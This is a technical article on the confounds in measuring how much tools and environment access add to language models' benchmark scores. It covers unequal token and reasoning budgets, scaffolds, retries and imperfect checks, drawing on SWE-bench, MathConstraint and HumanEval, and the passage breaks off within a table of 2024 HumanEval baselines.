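# Confounds in measuring how much tools and environment access add to language models' capability

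## What a comparison with and without tools measures

A language model takes in text and produces text. It answers one prompt and then stops, and it keeps no memory between calls. Developers extend what a model can do by connecting it to tools such as a code interpreter, a web browser or a shell (a command line for running programs and changing files). To find out how much the tools contribute, researchers usually run the same model on the same tasks with and without them, then subtract one success rate from the other. But the two runs almost always differ in more than the tools, so the result may not measure the tools' contribution alone.

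A model cannot run a program by itself. To use a tool, it writes a request in an agreed format, and other software carries out the request and returns the output to the model as text. This software is called the scaffold, and it also builds the model's prompts and decides when to retry or stop. Many writers call it a "harness", and makers of coding products tend to use that word for everything around the model. The glossary in Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) separates the two terms, using "scaffolding" for the instructions, tool descriptions and memory that the model works from and "harness" for the loop that calls the model and executes its requests. "Scaffold" in the broad sense covers both. A model together with its scaffold is an agent, and the environment is whatever the agent can act on and observe, such as a shell, a code repository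 or a website.

### A bug fix through a shell

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) includes the record of a run in which GPT-4 Turbo fixed a bug in Requests, a Python library for sending web requests. A user had reported that under Python 3.4 the library mishandled a request method supplied as raw bytes. It converted the bytes to the string `b'GET'`, including the `b` and quotation marks, instead of `GET`. The web server didn't recognize that method and returned "404 Not Found".

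The agent searched the repository for a file named in the user's report, got two matches and opened the one outside the build directory. The scaffold shows only 100 lines at a time, so the agent searched the file for the function the user had blamed and found it on line 428. It inserted a short check that decodes bytes into ordinary text. Then it wrote and ran a small script that sent a request whose method was given as bytes, and received the success code 200. It deleted the script and submitted its changes.

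The grader, the hidden procedure that decides whether a task counts as solved, started only after that. In this case it ran the library's unit tests, and the repair passed. The human developers had fixed the same bug by calling an existing helper function in the library, whereas the agent wrote new logic. The tests check behaviour, so this didn't affect the score. The success code from the agent's own script, by contrast, was a feedback check, which is a signal of correctness available to the model or scaffold during the work.

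An agent benchmark is a collection of such tasks, each with an environment and a grader. Each run at a task has a budget that limits tokens (the word fragments models read and write), turns, attempts, time or money. Yang and colleagues allowed four dollars per task, and when a run reached that limit, the scaffold submitted whatever edits the model had made.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the source of the Requests bug, first tested models on its tasks without any tools. A keyword search picked out files that looked relevant to the bug report, software pasted as many of them into the prompt as would fit, and the model wrote its whole repair in one response. With room for 27,000 tokens of files, the search missed every file that the human fix had edited in almost half of the tasks. A model with a shell can look for the right file itself instead of having to work from what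 the search supplied.

### The score and what it depends on

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write a benchmark score as B(M, H), a function of the model M and the harness H, and object that published results usually name only the model. A comparison of tool use needs more arguments than these two. Let T stand for the tools, I for the information within the agent's reach, B for the budget, D for the set of tasks and G for the grader. The score is then the average chance of success over the tasks:

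$$S(M, H, T, I, B; D, G) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{d \in D} \Pr[\,G \text{ accepts one try at } d\,]$$

The tool gain is a difference between two such scores, with the subscript 1 for the run with tools (the tool arm) and 0 for the run without (the no-tool arm):

$$\Delta = S(M, H_1, T, I_1, B_1; D, G_1) - S(M, H_0, \varnothing, I_0, B_0; D, G_0)$$

By definition, a comparison with and without tools keeps only the model and the tasks the same. *TIDE-Bench* (2026) uses "tool gain" for the result of such a comparison and reports weak or negative gains on mathematical tasks.

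If a model solves 30 of 100 tasks without tools and 50 with them, the tool gain is 20 percentage points. That figure doesn't show which tasks the model solved in each condition. The 50 may include all of the original 30, or only 25 of them and 25 new ones, in which case the model failed five tasks with tools that it had solved without them. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) identifies such losses by sorting test items both by their score without a tool and by their score when the model has to use it. Totals can also hide differences between models. When Jimenez and colleagues gave two models the files that needed editing, the models solved 110 and 91 tasks, but the higher-scoring model solved only 42% of the tasks that the other had solved.

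The number of tries needs stating too. The formula above counts one try per task, which researchers call pass@1. More generally pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n attempts at a problem, counting the c correct ones and computing

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

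averaged over all problems. The subtracted fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong. Their model, Codex, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100, without using a tool in either case.

Several arguments of the score usually change when the tools arrive:

- The budget grows. Without tools the model typically writes one response. The successful runs of GPT-4 Turbo in SWE-agent took a median of 12 steps, and each step is a further call to the model.
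- The prompt changes. In the tool arm it has to document the commands and fix a format for requests, and it often contains a worked demonstration and practical tips. Yang and colleagues wrote their tips after reading through failed runs on development tasks.
- The scaffold takes over some of the work. SWE-agent rejects an edit that would introduce a syntax error and shows the model the error message. A repair written in one response gets no such help.
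- More information comes within reach: the rest of the repository and, with a browser, any page that happens to contain the answer.
- Feedback checks appear. A model that can run its code can find out that a repair has failed and try again, so a single try at the task holds several attempts at the solution.
- Sometimes the grader changes as well. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of booking a flight, where the thing to grade is whether a reservation exists in the database, whatever the agent's last message claims. Without an environment there is only the message to grade.

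A comparison with and without tools cannot hold everything else fixed. Giving a model a browser also gives it access to information, and a scaffold without tools has no tool calls to run. The phrase "no tools" is also ambiguous. SWE-bench applies it to a leaderboard on which every model works through a shell, meaning that the models get no special commands beyond the shell.

Yang and colleagues' results indicate roughly how much the choice of set-up matters. All four scores below come from GPT-4 Turbo on the same 300 tasks with the same kind of grader.

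| Set-up | Tasks solved | Average cost of a solved task |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved files, one response | 2.67% | $0.13 |
| Plain shell | 7.33% | $0.79 |
| Plain shell, with a worked demonstration in the prompt | 11.00% | $1.46 |
| SWE-agent | 18.00% | $1.67 |

The tool gain is 4.7, 8.3 or 15.3 points, depending on which row is compared with the top one. The model has the same tool at 7.33% and 11.00%, but at 11.00% it also has an example of how to use it. These scores are low compared with those of the far stronger models of 2026, but the ambiguity doesn't depend on the level of the scores.

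### Three meanings of "tool gain"

Suppose that in the invented example the model had a small token budget without tools and a large one with tools, and that someone then runs it without tools on the large budget and with tools on the small one. The new figures are also invented.

| Tasks solved out of 100 | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 30 | 40 |
| With tools | 35 | 50 |

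The original 20 points are the difference between the top-left and bottom-right cells of this table. This difference is the **deployment gain**, the whole effect of giving the model tools, including everything that normally comes with them. A company deciding whether to switch on a shell for its users wants this figure, as long as the users' runs will use about as many resources as the test runs did. If the model works for longer when it has a shell, the extra work is part of what the company gets and pays for.

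The **equal-budget gain** compares the two arms when both may use, or do use, the same amount of a stated resource. In the table it is 5 points at the small budget and 10 at the large one. It measures what the tools add beyond what the same resources would achieve without them. The gain can vary steeply with the budget, and its curve for tokens may differ from its curve for money or time. *You Know What I Mean* (2026), a benchmark in which models use tools to work out what a remark in a conversation refers to, tested Gemini-3-Flash on 280 examples with different limits on tool calls. Accuracy was 23.21% with one call, 63.93% with six and 73.93% with 16. Subtracting a no-tool score from these gives three quite different tool gains for the same model and tools.

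The table also shows why the 20 points have no unique split between tools and tokens. Adding the tools first takes the score from 30 to 35, which leaves 15 points for the tokens. Adding the tokens first takes it from 30 to 40, which leaves 10 for the tools. The split depends on which is added first because the extra tokens raise the score more when the agent can run its code.

The **best-attainable gain** is the difference between the highest scores that the two arms could reach, each with the scaffold, prompt and budget that suit it best:

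$$\Delta_{\text{best}} = \max_{H,B} S(\text{with tools}) - \max_{H,B} S(\text{without tools})$$

If enough work on prompts and enough tokens would bring the no-tool arm to 45 and the tool arm to 60, the gain in the best achievable score is 15 points. This gain reflects what tools let a model do that no amount of prompting or reasoning would, which matters to someone estimating what skilled users could get a model to do. Nobody can observe it directly, because nobody can try every scaffold. Sampling error aside, a measured score is only a lower bound on the best an arm can do, so the difference between two measured scores may be too high or too low. It is probably too high when developers have tuned the tool arm for months and run the other arm with a one-line prompt.

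Of the three meanings, only the best-attainable gain cannot be negative, because an agent with tools can always choose not to use them. *Are Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4.1-mini school arithmetic problems padded with irrelevant but related text. The model got 90.72% right by reasoning in writing and 76.60% right with a calculator and the usual procedure for calling it. The 14-point loss is a valid result for that set-up, but it can't mean that a calculator lowers the best score the model could reach, so the model must have been performing below its best in the tool condition. To find the cause of the loss, the paper also tested the model with a no-op tool, a placebo that the model can call but that returns nothing useful.

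Whether something counts as a confound therefore depends on which gain is being measured. Extra tokens distort an estimate of the equal-budget gain, but their effect is part of the deployment gain. The effect of a hand-tuned scaffold is also part of the deployment gain if the company will ship that scaffold. Tuning doesn't distort the best-attainable gain either, provided the no-tool arm is tuned with equal care. The effect of information fetched by a browser usually counts whichever gain is measured, because browsers are meant to fetch information.

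Contamination is the exposure of a model or scaffold to the test tasks or their answers, whether in training or during the test. It invalidates all three gains as measures of programming ability. If an agent repairs an old bug by finding the published fix online, for example, its success is weak evidence that it can repair bugs nobody has fixed yet. A grader that accepts faulty work more readily from one arm than from the other also invalidates the gains.

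### The benchmarks that recur

HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues released in 2021, consists of 164 hand-written Python problems. The model gets the opening line of a function and a description of what the function should do. Unit tests, an average of 7.7 per problem, then check the code the model writes.

SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python repositories, each built from a real issue report and the change that resolved it. A task counts as solved only if the repair passes every test selected for it. At least one of these tests failed because of the issue, and the others check that the rest of the code still works. The 300 tasks in the table above are a subset called SWE-bench Lite. SWE-bench Verified, released with OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), is a subset of 500 tasks that human annotators checked for clear descriptions and fair tests. *What skills does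 SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports the annotators' estimates that an experienced engineer could complete around 90% of these tasks within an hour. The research group Epoch AI runs its own tests on 484 of the 500 and now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. SWE-bench Pro is a later and harder benchmark of the same type.

SWE-bench has two leaderboards for its Verified tasks. One accepts any system, including those that generate several repairs and choose among them, and the other runs every model through the same minimal scaffold. According to ICLR Blogposts' *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Agent Evaluation*, score differences reflect the models when the scaffold is fixed, but reflect whole systems when entrants can choose it. Neither leaderboard pairs each entry with a matching run without tools, so neither can be used to measure how much tools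 add.

WebArena tests agents in a browser on working copies of an online shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system, plus a map. It has 812 tasks, and people succeed at them about 78% of the time, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). In one task from *WebArena* (2023), the agent has to look up the art museums in Pittsburgh, plan a route between them on the map and write the route into a file in a code repository.

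Tau-bench simulates customer service in settings such as retail and airline booking, with a second language model playing the customer. Terminal-Bench consists of complete technical tasks in a command-line environment, such as building the Linux kernel from source or training a machine-learning model.

### The critique of 2024

Much of the current criticism of agent evaluation goes back to *AI Agents That Matter*, a July 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor, Benedikt Stroebl and three colleagues at Princeton University. Benchmarks at the time mostly ranked agents by accuracy alone. The Princeton group asked evaluators to control for cost, standardise their procedures and keep a holdout, a set of tasks that developers never see and that is used only for the final measurement. In an accompanying post, *New paper*, they compared the field to the early days of machine learning, before shared tests became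 the norm. They also distinguished between two groups that had been using the same leaderboards. Researchers who build models want to know which training changes improve accuracy, while programmers who build products want to know which system to buy, which depends partly on its cost in dollars.

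## Unequal budgets of tokens, turns and reasoning

A model without tools usually answers in one call, while a run with tools needs another call for every step. *Optimizing Agentic Language Model Inference via Speculative Tool Calls* (2025) explains that after a tool has run, the scaffold sends a new request containing the original prompt, the text so far and the tool's output. The server must process all of this before the model can write its next token, so each round adds new text and requires the old text to be processed again.

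The reading grows faster than the writing. Suppose the prompt has p tokens, each of n calls generates g tokens, and every call but the last brings back o tokens of tool output. The model then generates ng tokens and reads

$$np + \frac{n(n-1)}{2}\,(g+o)$$

In the invented example, suppose the prompt is 1,000 tokens long. The tool arm makes eight calls, generating 500 tokens for each and receiving 500 tokens of output each time, while the no-tool arm writes 4,000 tokens in a single response. Both arms generate 4,000 tokens per task, but the tool arm reads 36,000 tokens across its eight calls and the no-tool arm reads 1,000. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that cost in real agent runs often rose with the square of the number of tool calls. Among runs with contexts of similar size, those with more calls cost 1.6 to 26 times as much.

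When the tool arm gets more computation in this way, the measured gain tends to overstate the equal-budget gain.

### MathConstraint and the number of rounds

*MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) records results with and without tools in enough detail to show how much they depend on the budget. The benchmark has 329 combinatorial problems of 39 types, such as colouring a graph with a limited number of colours. Each problem was included only after at least one leading model had failed it. The model must either produce a solution that meets every condition or state correctly that none exists. A conventional solver established in advance which problems have solutions, and it also checks the models' answers. Twelve models attempted each problem once without tools and once with a Python interpreter that came with solver libraries. The attempts with tools could use at most eight rounds.

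The six models that Pati and colleagues class as frontier models gained 28 points on average, from 43.8% to 71.8%. The mean gain across all twelve models was about 20 points, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b lost three points.

Pati and colleagues estimated scores under tighter limits by truncating the recorded runs instead of rerunning the models. They counted a run as a success at k rounds only if the model had given a correct final answer by then.

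| Model | No tools | 1 round | 2 rounds | 4 rounds | 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9% | 19.5% | 41.0% | 63.2% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6% | 3.3% | 30.4% | 59.3% | 77.5% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 18.5% | 0.0% | 6.1% | 33.7% | 70.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 58.1% | 7.9% | 28.0% | 45.3% | 66.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.5% | 1.5% | 31.9% | 31.9% | 31.9% |

GPT-5.5's tool gain is −47 points with a limit of one round, −26 with two, −4 with four and +14 with eight. At four rounds, eight of the twelve models score below their no-tool results, but at eight rounds only gpt-oss-120b does. Someone who had fixed the limit at four and scored the runs this way would have reported that solver access makes most models worse at constraint problems.

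The replayed scores are only lower bounds, and very loose ones at one and two rounds. The models were not told of a limit, so the runs contain exploratory steps that a model with only two rounds might have skipped. The replay also counts every unfinished run as a failure. Since 30.7% of the problems have no solution, a program that always answered "no solution" would score 30.7%, well above GPT-5.5's replayed score at one round. Submitting the answer seems to use a round too, because Llama's 278 code runs and 329 submissions on 329 tasks come to 1.84 per task, the same as its average number of rounds. If so, a run that ended after one round used no code output. A model told it had one round could ignore the interpreter and answer as it does without tools.

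So the replay shows how late in a run the successes arrive, and that the sign of a measured gain can depend on when the evaluator stops the run. It doesn't show that two rounds with a solver are worse than none. Pati and colleagues leave runs under smaller announced limits to future work, and GPT-5.5's gain with a known limit of four rounds could be well above −4.

### How hard the no-tool arm reasons

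Claude 4.6 Sonnet had the largest gain of the twelve, 52 points. It ran without extended thinking, in which a Claude model reasons at length before answering, whereas GPT-5.5 ran at high reasoning effort and gained 14 points. Without tools, Sonnet submitted an invalid solution on 175 of the 329 problems. With tools, it used Python loops and solver calls to do the searching it had not done in text. Pati and colleagues conclude that tool rounds and reasoning can partly substitute for each other. Sonnet's no-tool score is therefore a poor baseline for measuring what tools add to a model that reasons at length. The size of the distortion is unknown because Sonnet was not also run with extended thinking. Comparing Sonnet with GPT-5.5 doesn't isolate the effect of the setting, since the models differ in other ways too.

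OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports scores with and without tools for the same model at three levels of reasoning effort. The figures below are for gpt-oss-120b on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions from many fields.

| Test | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 56.3 → 75.4 (+19.1) | 80.4 → 87.9 (+7.5) | 95.8 → 96.6 (+0.8) |
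| AIME 2025 | 50.4 → 72.9 (+22.5) | 80.0 → 91.6 (+11.6) | 92.5 → 97.9 (+5.4) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5.2 → 9.1 (+3.9) | 8.6 → 11.3 (+2.7) | 14.9 → 19.0 (+4.1) |

On AIME 2024, the tool gain almost disappears as effort rises, partly because only 4.2 points were left to gain at high effort. On AIME 2025, tools remove 45% of the failures at low effort and 72% at high effort, so by that measure they help more when the model reasons more. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam hardly changes. In competitive programming, the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, lost 115 rating points with tools at low effort and gained 286 at high effort. More reasoning in both arms can therefore shrink or enlarge a tool gain. Unequal reasoning is a simpler problem, because a no-tool arm that reasons less than it could makes the tool look better. On AIME 2024, this effect was large enough that gpt-oss-120b scored higher at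 medium effort without tools than at low effort with them.

Setting both arms of one model to "high" is a reasonable precaution, but the label doesn't fix how much computation each arm uses. *AutoformBench* (2026), a test of translating advanced mathematics into a formal proof language, warns that effort labels are specific to each provider. Lowering the setting had little observed effect on Claude Fable 5 and a modest effect on Claude Opus 5, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved substantially fewer problems.

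A limit on output can weaken the no-tool arm too. Pati and colleagues set a maximum of 16,384 output tokens. Such limits normally apply to each call, so a run with several rounds gets a new allowance each time, while a single long answer has to fit into one. GPT-5.5 failed 55 problems without tools because its output hit a length limit, compared with 10 with tools. For Opus 4.7, the figures were 128 and 4. GPT-5.5 would surely not have solved all 55 with a higher limit, since long answers tend to go with hard problems, but doing so would have raised its no-tool score to 83.6%, above its score with tools. Solving a third of them would have reduced the gain from tools from 14 points to about eight.

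### Which resource to match

Whether the tool arm has the larger budget depends on what the evaluator counts. *MathConstraint* shows this in its appendix, which reports average usage per problem.

| Model and arm | Tokens generated | Tokens read | Seconds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no tools | 9,119 | 1,761 | 175 | $0.282 |
| GPT-5.5, tools | 4,030 | 8,051 | 91 | $0.151 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no tools | 16,732 | 1,438 | 126 | $0.425 |
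| Claude Opus 4.7, tools | 4,547 | 18,894 | 68 | $0.208 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet, no tools | 4,259 | 1,161 | 51 | $0.067 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet, tools | 5,702 | 29,344 | 94 | $0.174 |

With tools, GPT-5.5 read more than four times as many tokens but generated fewer than half as many and took about half the time. It also cost about half as much, because its output tokens cost six times as much as its input tokens. Sonnet, which did little reasoning without tools, read and generated more tokens with them, took longer and cost more. Nine of the twelve models generated fewer tokens with tools, but ten used more input and output tokens combined.

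A comparison can be conclusive even when budgets are unequal. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives a rule for judging systems of several communicating models that also works for tools. For a given resource, a higher score supports a gain only if the baseline used at least as much of that resource. If the baseline used no more and scored at least as well, the gain is ruled out. In all other cases the question stays open.

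By this rule, GPT-5.5's 14-point gain can't be explained by extra generated tokens, time or money. It could still be explained by extra total tokens, since the tool arm used 11% more. Sonnet's 52-point gain could be explained by extra use of any resource in the table. The clearest evidence of a gain without extra resources comes from an easier companion set of 266 problems, where GPT-5.5 solved 11 more problems with tools than without, using fewer total tokens, less time and less money. But that gain is relative to one particular no-tool baseline, and a better-run one might do better for the same money.

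An evaluator who wants the budgets to be equal has several resources to choose from, and the choice can change the result:

- An equal allowance sets the same limit for both arms but doesn't make them spend the same. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave Gemini 2.5 models a fixed budget for reasoning. In a single call the visible reasoning levelled off well below the budget, while a system that split the same budget among several calls produced more of it. Spending also depends on success, because failed runs tend to continue to the limit, as they did in *AutoformBench*.
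- Equal generated tokens leave out everything the model reads, so a tool can bring in long outputs at no charge. But generation is where most of the model's running time goes. Servers keep the processed history in a cache, and in the agent runs that *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) measured, generating text took 91.0 to 98.6% of model time.
- Equal processed tokens charge the tool arm for each rereading. In the invented example the tool arm processes 40,000 tokens, so the no-tool arm could generate 39,000 where it previously generated 4,000. Because cached text is cheap to reread, this is a harsh test of the tool.
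- Equal turns are difficult to arrange, because a model without tools has no reason to take a second turn unless the scaffold asks it to check its answer or try again.
- Equal time takes in the waiting for tools, which users notice, but it varies with the provider and the hardware.
- Equal money is what a buyer cares about, though it depends on the price list. The agents in *Agentic Repository Mining* (2026) paid 10% of the normal input price for cached text. If generated tokens cost five times as much as newly read ones, the tool arm in the invented example costs 2.7 times as much as the no-tool arm without caching, and 1.5 times as much with cached text at that discount.

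The same pair of invented runs can be equal, or differ by a factor of 1.5, 2.7 or eight. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) proposes a single unit that depends less on price lists, the "prefill token equivalent", which is the hardware resources needed to read one token. It converts generated tokens into this unit using a factor that depends on the model's size and shape and on the ratio of the hardware's computing speed to its data transfer speed. Two laboratories using different hardware could therefore still reach different totals for the same run.

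*Interaction Scaling* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard coding tasks under two conditions with equal budgets, at three budget levels. In one condition the model could only reason, while in the other it could run tests and revise its code.

| Token allowance | Reasoning only | With test feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60.0% | 57.8% | −2.2 points |
| 5,000 | 73.3% | 93.3% | +20.0 points |
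| 20,000 | 73.3% | 97.8% | +24.5 points |

Feedback made no useful difference at a small budget, but it helped more than extra reasoning at a large one. However, reserving more of the reasoning arm's budget for thinking raised its score to 86.7%, a gain of two tasks out of 15, and would have roughly halved the feedback arm's lead at the large budget. The same tests guided the revisions and decided the score, which favours the feedback arm at any budget. The experiment is good evidence that a gain measured at equal budgets varies with the budget, but weak evidence of how large the gain is.

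### A few tokens of code can replace thousands of words

Equal token budgets can also let a model with tools do far more computation than one without. If a problem requires checking ten million numbers, a Python loop to check them takes a few dozen tokens to write, however many numbers there are. A model that does the same checks in text needs tokens for each number and would run out long before the end. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, call this difference token efficiency. They give the example of a system of n linear equations in n unknowns, which takes a few tokens to solve by calling a numerical library and on the order of n³ tokens to solve by writing out the full elimination.

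They turn this into a theorem by grouping together all the responses that carry out the same algorithm. A strategy [y] is feasible for a model M on problem x under a token budget B if at least one response in the group fits the budget and has some chance of occurring:

$$[y] \in \mathrm{supp}_B(M) \iff \exists\, y' \in [y]:\; M(y' \mid x) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ \mathrm{cost}(y') \le B$$

The cost includes the prompt, the model's text and everything that passes to and from the tool. According to the theorem, for any budget there are problems large enough that a model with an interpreter has strictly more feasible strategies than the same model without one. The model with the interpreter can use every strategy available to the text-only model by not calling the tool. It also has additional strategies on large problems, because the cost of writing out some algorithms step by step grows with the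 size of the problem until it exceeds the budget, while the code stays short.

The basic point is sound, but the theorem is narrower than it looks, because it counts strategies and a model can reach the same answer with a different strategy. For example, a model can find the sum of the first ten million whole numbers with a formula instead of adding them up. The first step also ignores the tokens needed to describe the tool in the prompt, which can push a response that only just fitted over the limit. Code can also be long. If the model has to copy a large matrix into its program, every entry uses tokens.

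Lin and Xu's own experiment doesn't isolate the tool's effect, because the model with the tool also had extra training. They compared Qwen3-8B with a version they had trained by reinforcement learning to use Python, allowing 256 attempts per problem. Of 512 difficult competition problems, the tool version solved 15.4% that the plain model never solved, and the plain model solved 1.8% that the tool version didn't. The tool version was also about nine points ahead on the problems least suited to computation, and savings on long calculations don't readily explain that lead. Lin and Xu attribute part of the advantage to the model testing conjectures with short programs, but the extra training could also have contributed.

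If token efficiency explains much of the tool gain, text-only models should fall behind on problems that need a long search, and giving them more tokens should not close the gap. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) found such a pattern in competition mathematics, where problems dominated by algorithmic search remained hard for larger models that reasoned only in text. *MathConstraint* fits less well, because the correlation between the logarithm of solver time and accuracy was almost the same without tools (−0.15) as with them (−0.14). If solver time is a fair measure of how much searching a problem needs, accuracy should fall faster without tools as solver time rises. But solver time may be a poor guide to how long a solution in text would be.

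Tools can also save tokens without raising the score. *TIDE-Bench* found that code could reduce token use on the mathematics sets MATH and Omni-MATH, apparently because short programs replaced long written working, while accuracy barely changed or fell. This saving doesn't appear in a comparison of scores alone. Under a matched token budget, the model with tools could use the saved tokens to check its work, which might change the result.

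No token limit makes the computation in the two arms equal, because the token count leaves out the interpreter's work. In *MathConstraint*, a single code run could last up to 60 seconds. Matching tokens is still reasonable, since computation that the model doesn't have to write out is a large part of what an interpreter offers, and subtracting it would remove much of the benefit being measured. But a gain at equal tokens shows only that the model accomplishes more per token with the tool, not that it reasons better. An evaluator interested in total computation should report the tools' running time alongside the tokens.

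### Multi-agent systems at equal budgets

Research on multi-agent systems, in which several model instances divide up a task or criticise each other's answers, has had the same problem. A team makes more calls than a single model, but in early comparisons researchers often credited the whole improvement to teamwork. In 2026 several studies made the budgets more equal. Tran and Kiela gave single models and five kinds of team the same number of reasoning tokens on questions that require combining several facts. The single model was best, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning.

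Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, improved the prompts of a single agent and of a three-role team, with the same budget of model calls for each. On 134 simulated household tasks, the team then succeeded 76.9% of the time and the single agent 75.4%, a difference well within chance, even though the team used 1.8 times as many calls per task in the test. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies, in which a team had beaten a single answer from one model in 123 comparisons. In 53 of these, the advantage disappeared once the single model could sample several answers.

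These results make it more plausible that unequal budgets account for part of many tool gains, but they don't imply that tool gains would vanish in the same way. Tran and Kiela argue on theoretical grounds that messages between agents can't add information about the answer, because they are derived from a context that a single agent could read in full. A web page or a test result, however, can add information that wasn't in the context. The output of a calculation follows in principle from what the model already has, but working it out in text may take more tokens than any budget allows.

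## Retries and the missing baselines of equal cost

A model with tools can make several attempts at the answer in a single run, and extra attempts raise the success rate even if the model gets no better at the task. When the model without tools answers only once, the measured gain from tools includes the effect of these extra attempts.

### What repetition alone adds

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and a perfect feedback check ends the run at the first correct answer. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of success is

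$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The average of this over the tasks is pass@k. The perfect check makes pass@k an achievable success rate because it picks out the correct attempt.

The size of the effect depends on how p varies between tasks. In the invented example, the model solves 30 of 100 tasks without tools and 50 with them. If p were 0.3 on every task, two attempts would solve 51 tasks and five would solve 83. If the model always solved the same 30 tasks and never any others, five attempts would still solve 30. If p were 0.6 on half of the tasks and 0 on the rest, five attempts would solve about 49, almost as many as the model solves with tools. The single-attempt score is 30% in all three cases, so an evaluator has to run the no-tool arm several times to find out how much repetition would add.

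A run stops when it succeeds, so retries add fewer attempts than the limit suggests. In the intermediate case, with a limit of five, the average is 3.3 attempts per task. The number of attempts per solved task still doubles, from 3.3 without retries to 6.7, because the solvable tasks drop out early and most later attempts go to tasks the model can't solve. Huang (2026) proves in *The Retry Tax* that retrying always raises the cost per solved task if p differs between tasks, provided that attempts are independent and equally expensive.

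Huang also replayed recorded runs of GPT-5 in the OpenHands scaffold, four for each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. One attempt solved 59.7% of the tasks, two solved 66.1%, three 68.5% and four 70.0%. If every attempt at every task had a 59.7% chance of success, four attempts would have solved 97%. The average cost of a solved task rose from $0.70 to $1.32, and each extra task that the fourth attempt solved cost about $10. The replay stops retrying a task once the benchmark's grader accepts a run. Users don't have that grader, so 70.0% is the most they could expect from four independent runs of this agent.

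### Checks that accept wrong answers

Most real checks make mistakes. Rejecting a correct answer usually costs only another attempt, but accepting a wrong one ends the run with a failure. If the check accepts a fraction f of wrong answers and all correct ones, a run continues after an attempt only if the answer was wrong and the check rejected it. The chance of success within k attempts is then

$$p\sum_{r=0}^{k-1}\big[(1-p)(1-f)\big]^r$$

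which approaches p / (p + (1 − p)f) as k grows. With f = 0.1, the limit is 94% for a task with p = 0.6 and 34% for a task with p = 0.05. With a perfect check, both would approach 100%.

The table applies this to the intermediate case of the invented example, where half the tasks have p = 0.6 and half have p = 0.

| Attempts allowed | Average attempts used, perfect check | Solved, perfect check | Solved, f = 0.1 | Wrong answers accepted, f = 0.1 |
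|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 12.2 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 46.8 | 44.7 | 16.5 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 49.5 | 46.6 | 23.6 |

A check that accepts one wrong answer in ten lowers the result of five attempts only from about 49 to about 47. But going from one attempt to five more than triples the number of wrong answers it accepts, mostly on tasks the model can't solve, where every attempt is another chance to accept one. If accepting a wrong answer does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, two attempts are best, and five are no better than one.

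Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect on HumanEval in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They drew at least 200 solutions per problem from each model, checked them with HumanEval's own tests, and graded the passing solutions on a much larger set of tests. Weaker models' passing solutions failed the larger set more often. If HumanEval's own tests had also been used for grading, these false acceptances would have counted as successes. Some models would have scored lower with unlimited attempts than GPT-4o did with one. When they set the penalty for a false acceptance at four times the value of a correct answer, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that analysis, even with computation treated as free. The problems were short and the models are now old, but the limit follows from the formula and applies to any model.

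### The HumanEval baselines of 2024

*AI Agents That Matter*, the paper that made this problem widely known, examined three agents with high reported scores on HumanEval. HumanEval's problem descriptions include example tests, so an agent can test a draft program before submitting it. All three agents use an elaborate procedure when a draft fails. LDB debugs the program by following its execution step by step, Reflexion has the model write down why the draft was wrong before it tries again, and LATS explores a branching set of alternative solutions.

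The Princeton group compared them with three simple baselines:

- **Retry** calls the same model up to five times, stopping when a program passes the example tests.
- **Warming** does the same but raises the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's output is, from 0 to 0.5 over the five attempts.
- **Escalation** starts with a small, cheap model, Llama-3 8B, and moves to GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and finally GPT-4 as each one fails.

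The group knew of no earlier paper that had compared its own agent with any of these baselines on HumanEval. They ran every system five times on all 164 problems. Every system in the table except escalation used GPT-4 throughout.

| System | Mean accuracy | Range over five runs | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one call | 89.6% | 87.8–90.9% | $1.93 |
| Retry | 92.0% | 91.4–92.7% | $2.51 |
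| Warming | 93.2% | 92.1–93.9% | $2.45 |
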